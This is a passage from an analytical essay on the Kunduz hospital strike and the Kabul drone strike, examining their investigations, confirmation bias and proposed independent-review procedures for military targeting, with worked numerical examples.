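About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody matched them to the list. The crew had been watching the hospital for more than an hour and still had a working voice radio. If they had sent the coordinates when they first chose the compound, the staff would have had plenty of time to look them up.

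The crew did try to check the target, but everyone they asked was relying on the same Afghan description. The Pentagon's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of training slides about the strike, asks whether the aircraft, the ground force or the command staff has primary responsibility for identifying a target. If that was unclear on the night, each group could have assumed that another had identified the target. The decision didn't benefit from legal expertise either. Lawyers at every command had provided training on the rules for using force, but Hickman found that the tactical commander was unsure which authority he was acting under.

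Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, blamed human error made worse by failures of process and equipment. He also noted that no single system existed for checking proposed targets against the list of protected sites. He approved recommendations that included a review after every strike on a building, written instructions for using the list, and backup plans for communications. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the inquiry identified 16 service members for possible discipline. Campbell concluded that some had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not call their failures a war crime because they were unintentional. The penalties were administrative, such as reprimands and removal from command.

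### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and roughly 170 Afghans. American forces had received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a Toyota Corolla, and they spent eight hours tracking a white one driven by an employee of an aid organisation.

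According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, the car stopped at the aid organisation's headquarters, but commanders didn't know what the building was. Analysts later watched men load what were probably containers of water, which the analysts took for explosives. The Pentagon said the commander of the strike team in Kabul decided to strike.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, led a review by people outside that chain of command. His team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he found no violation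 of the law and no criminal negligence, and that he called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

A simple calculation shows how a group can convince itself of something the evidence doesn't support. Suppose the analysts begin with a 10 percent chance that the driver is a bomber. They then see him do four things that an aid worker would be just as likely to do, such as loading heavy containers. The chance should still be 10 percent. But if they assume a bomber is twice as likely as an aid worker to do each of these things, their estimate rises to 64 percent. Adding analysts who interpret the actions the same way makes the group more confident without giving it any more evidence.

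Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that a child was detectable in the footage two minutes before the strike. Said stressed that he had weeks to study what the team had to absorb in hours. He also thought better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike.

Said's review recommended a "red team", someone whose job is to question the group's interpretation. In Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he imagines this person telling the others that what they are seeing could be hostile or "very benign". That reminder would have been useful in Kabul, but a challenger with the same video could only have pointed out that the containers might hold water. Someone who could find out which organisation used the building would have had an actual reason to stop the strike.

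Kunduz also shows that a challenger with good evidence can fail to stop an attack. The sensor operator there was already acting as a challenger, but the others acknowledged his doubt and carried on. An assigned challenger therefore needs a rule that the attack waits until someone answers the objection with evidence from a different source.

### Procedures that might keep reviewers independent

To compare the drawbacks of independent review, suppose that 20 of the two hundred buildings on the list are mistakes and 180 are lawful targets. Suppose also that each of three reviewers, working independently, refuses 60 percent of the mistakes and 5 percent of the lawful targets, and that each review takes ten minutes.

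Reviewers could record their judgements separately before any discussion, so that a confident colleague or senior officer can't sway them. This takes 100 hours of work instead of 33, though three people working in parallel finish as quickly as one. They would disagree about roughly 40 buildings, and discussing each for 15 minutes would take another ten hours. The way they settle these disagreements determines how many lawful attacks they reject.

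They could also make these judgements without seeing the program's recommendation, but they would lose good advice as well as bad. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some people saw an AI's two most likely answers, while others had AI help on parts of the problem without seeing its answers. Those who saw the answers did 25.1 percentage points better when the AI was right, and there was no significant difference when it was wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also found that people reviewing court cases gained more from the AI's correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. An armed force could show the recommendation to two reviewers and withhold it from the third, who would be less likely to repeat the program's mistakes.

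Separate judgements don't help if everyone relies on the same outdated record, so reviewers also need separate sources. One reviewer could compare the weapon's actual aiming point with the list of protected sites. At Kunduz, that comparison would have taken moments and prevented no lawful attacks. Getting a new satellite image takes longer. If it arrives a day later and one lawful target in ten has lost its military use by then, the force loses the chance to attack 18 of the 180 lawful targets. The loss would be much greater if the targets were vehicles, and people could die if the force delayed an attack on a real car bomb.

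An assigned challenger who spends five minutes on each building adds about 17 hours. If objections to one in twenty lawful targets go unanswered until the opportunity passes, the force loses nine lawful attacks. A challenger who objects to everything may also become easy to ignore. Commanders could rotate the job and record which objections turned out to be right.

Giving each discipline a veto catches the most errors, but only if the reviewers are independent:

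| Rule | Mistakes refused (of 20) | Lawful targets refused (of 180) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 12 | 9 | 0.55 |
| Any of three can refuse | 18.7 | 25.7 | 0.79 |
| Two of three must refuse | 13 | 1.3 | 0.64 |
| Any of three can refuse, but all miss the same mistakes | 12 | 25.7 | 0.46 |

In the last row, the reviewers miss the same mistakes but object to different lawful attacks. Three reviewers with vetoes then do worse than one, because they catch no more mistakes and block almost three times as many lawful attacks.

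The team would refuse fewer lawful targets if each specialist could veto an attack only for reasons within her own field. The engineer could stop an attack because the weapon confuses two kinds of radar, but not because she doubts the analyst's reading of a photograph. Suppose again that each specialist catches 90 percent of mistakes in her own field and 45 percent elsewhere, and that her needless refusals are spread evenly across the three fields. Limiting the vetoes then reduces the number of lawful targets refused from 26 to about 9, but raises the number of mistakes let through from 0.6 to 2. The unlimited veto is better if one mistaken strike is worse than losing about 12 lawful attacks, so a commander who thinks a strike on civilians is fifty times as bad as a missed target should keep it.

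Reviewing strikes afterwards doesn't block lawful attacks, but it comes too late for the people already hit. Examining 160 struck buildings at two hours each would take 320 hours. The reviewers should work outside the chain of command that approved the strikes, as Said's team did. Other units need to see the findings, but the full report on Kabul is classified.

Auditors can also plant mistakes to test whether the reviewers are independent. Suppose they plant 100 and each of three reviewers catches 60. If the reviewers are independent, only about six mistakes should get past all three. If 30 do, the reviewers probably share a bad source or assumption, and the auditors can examine those 30 cases to find it.
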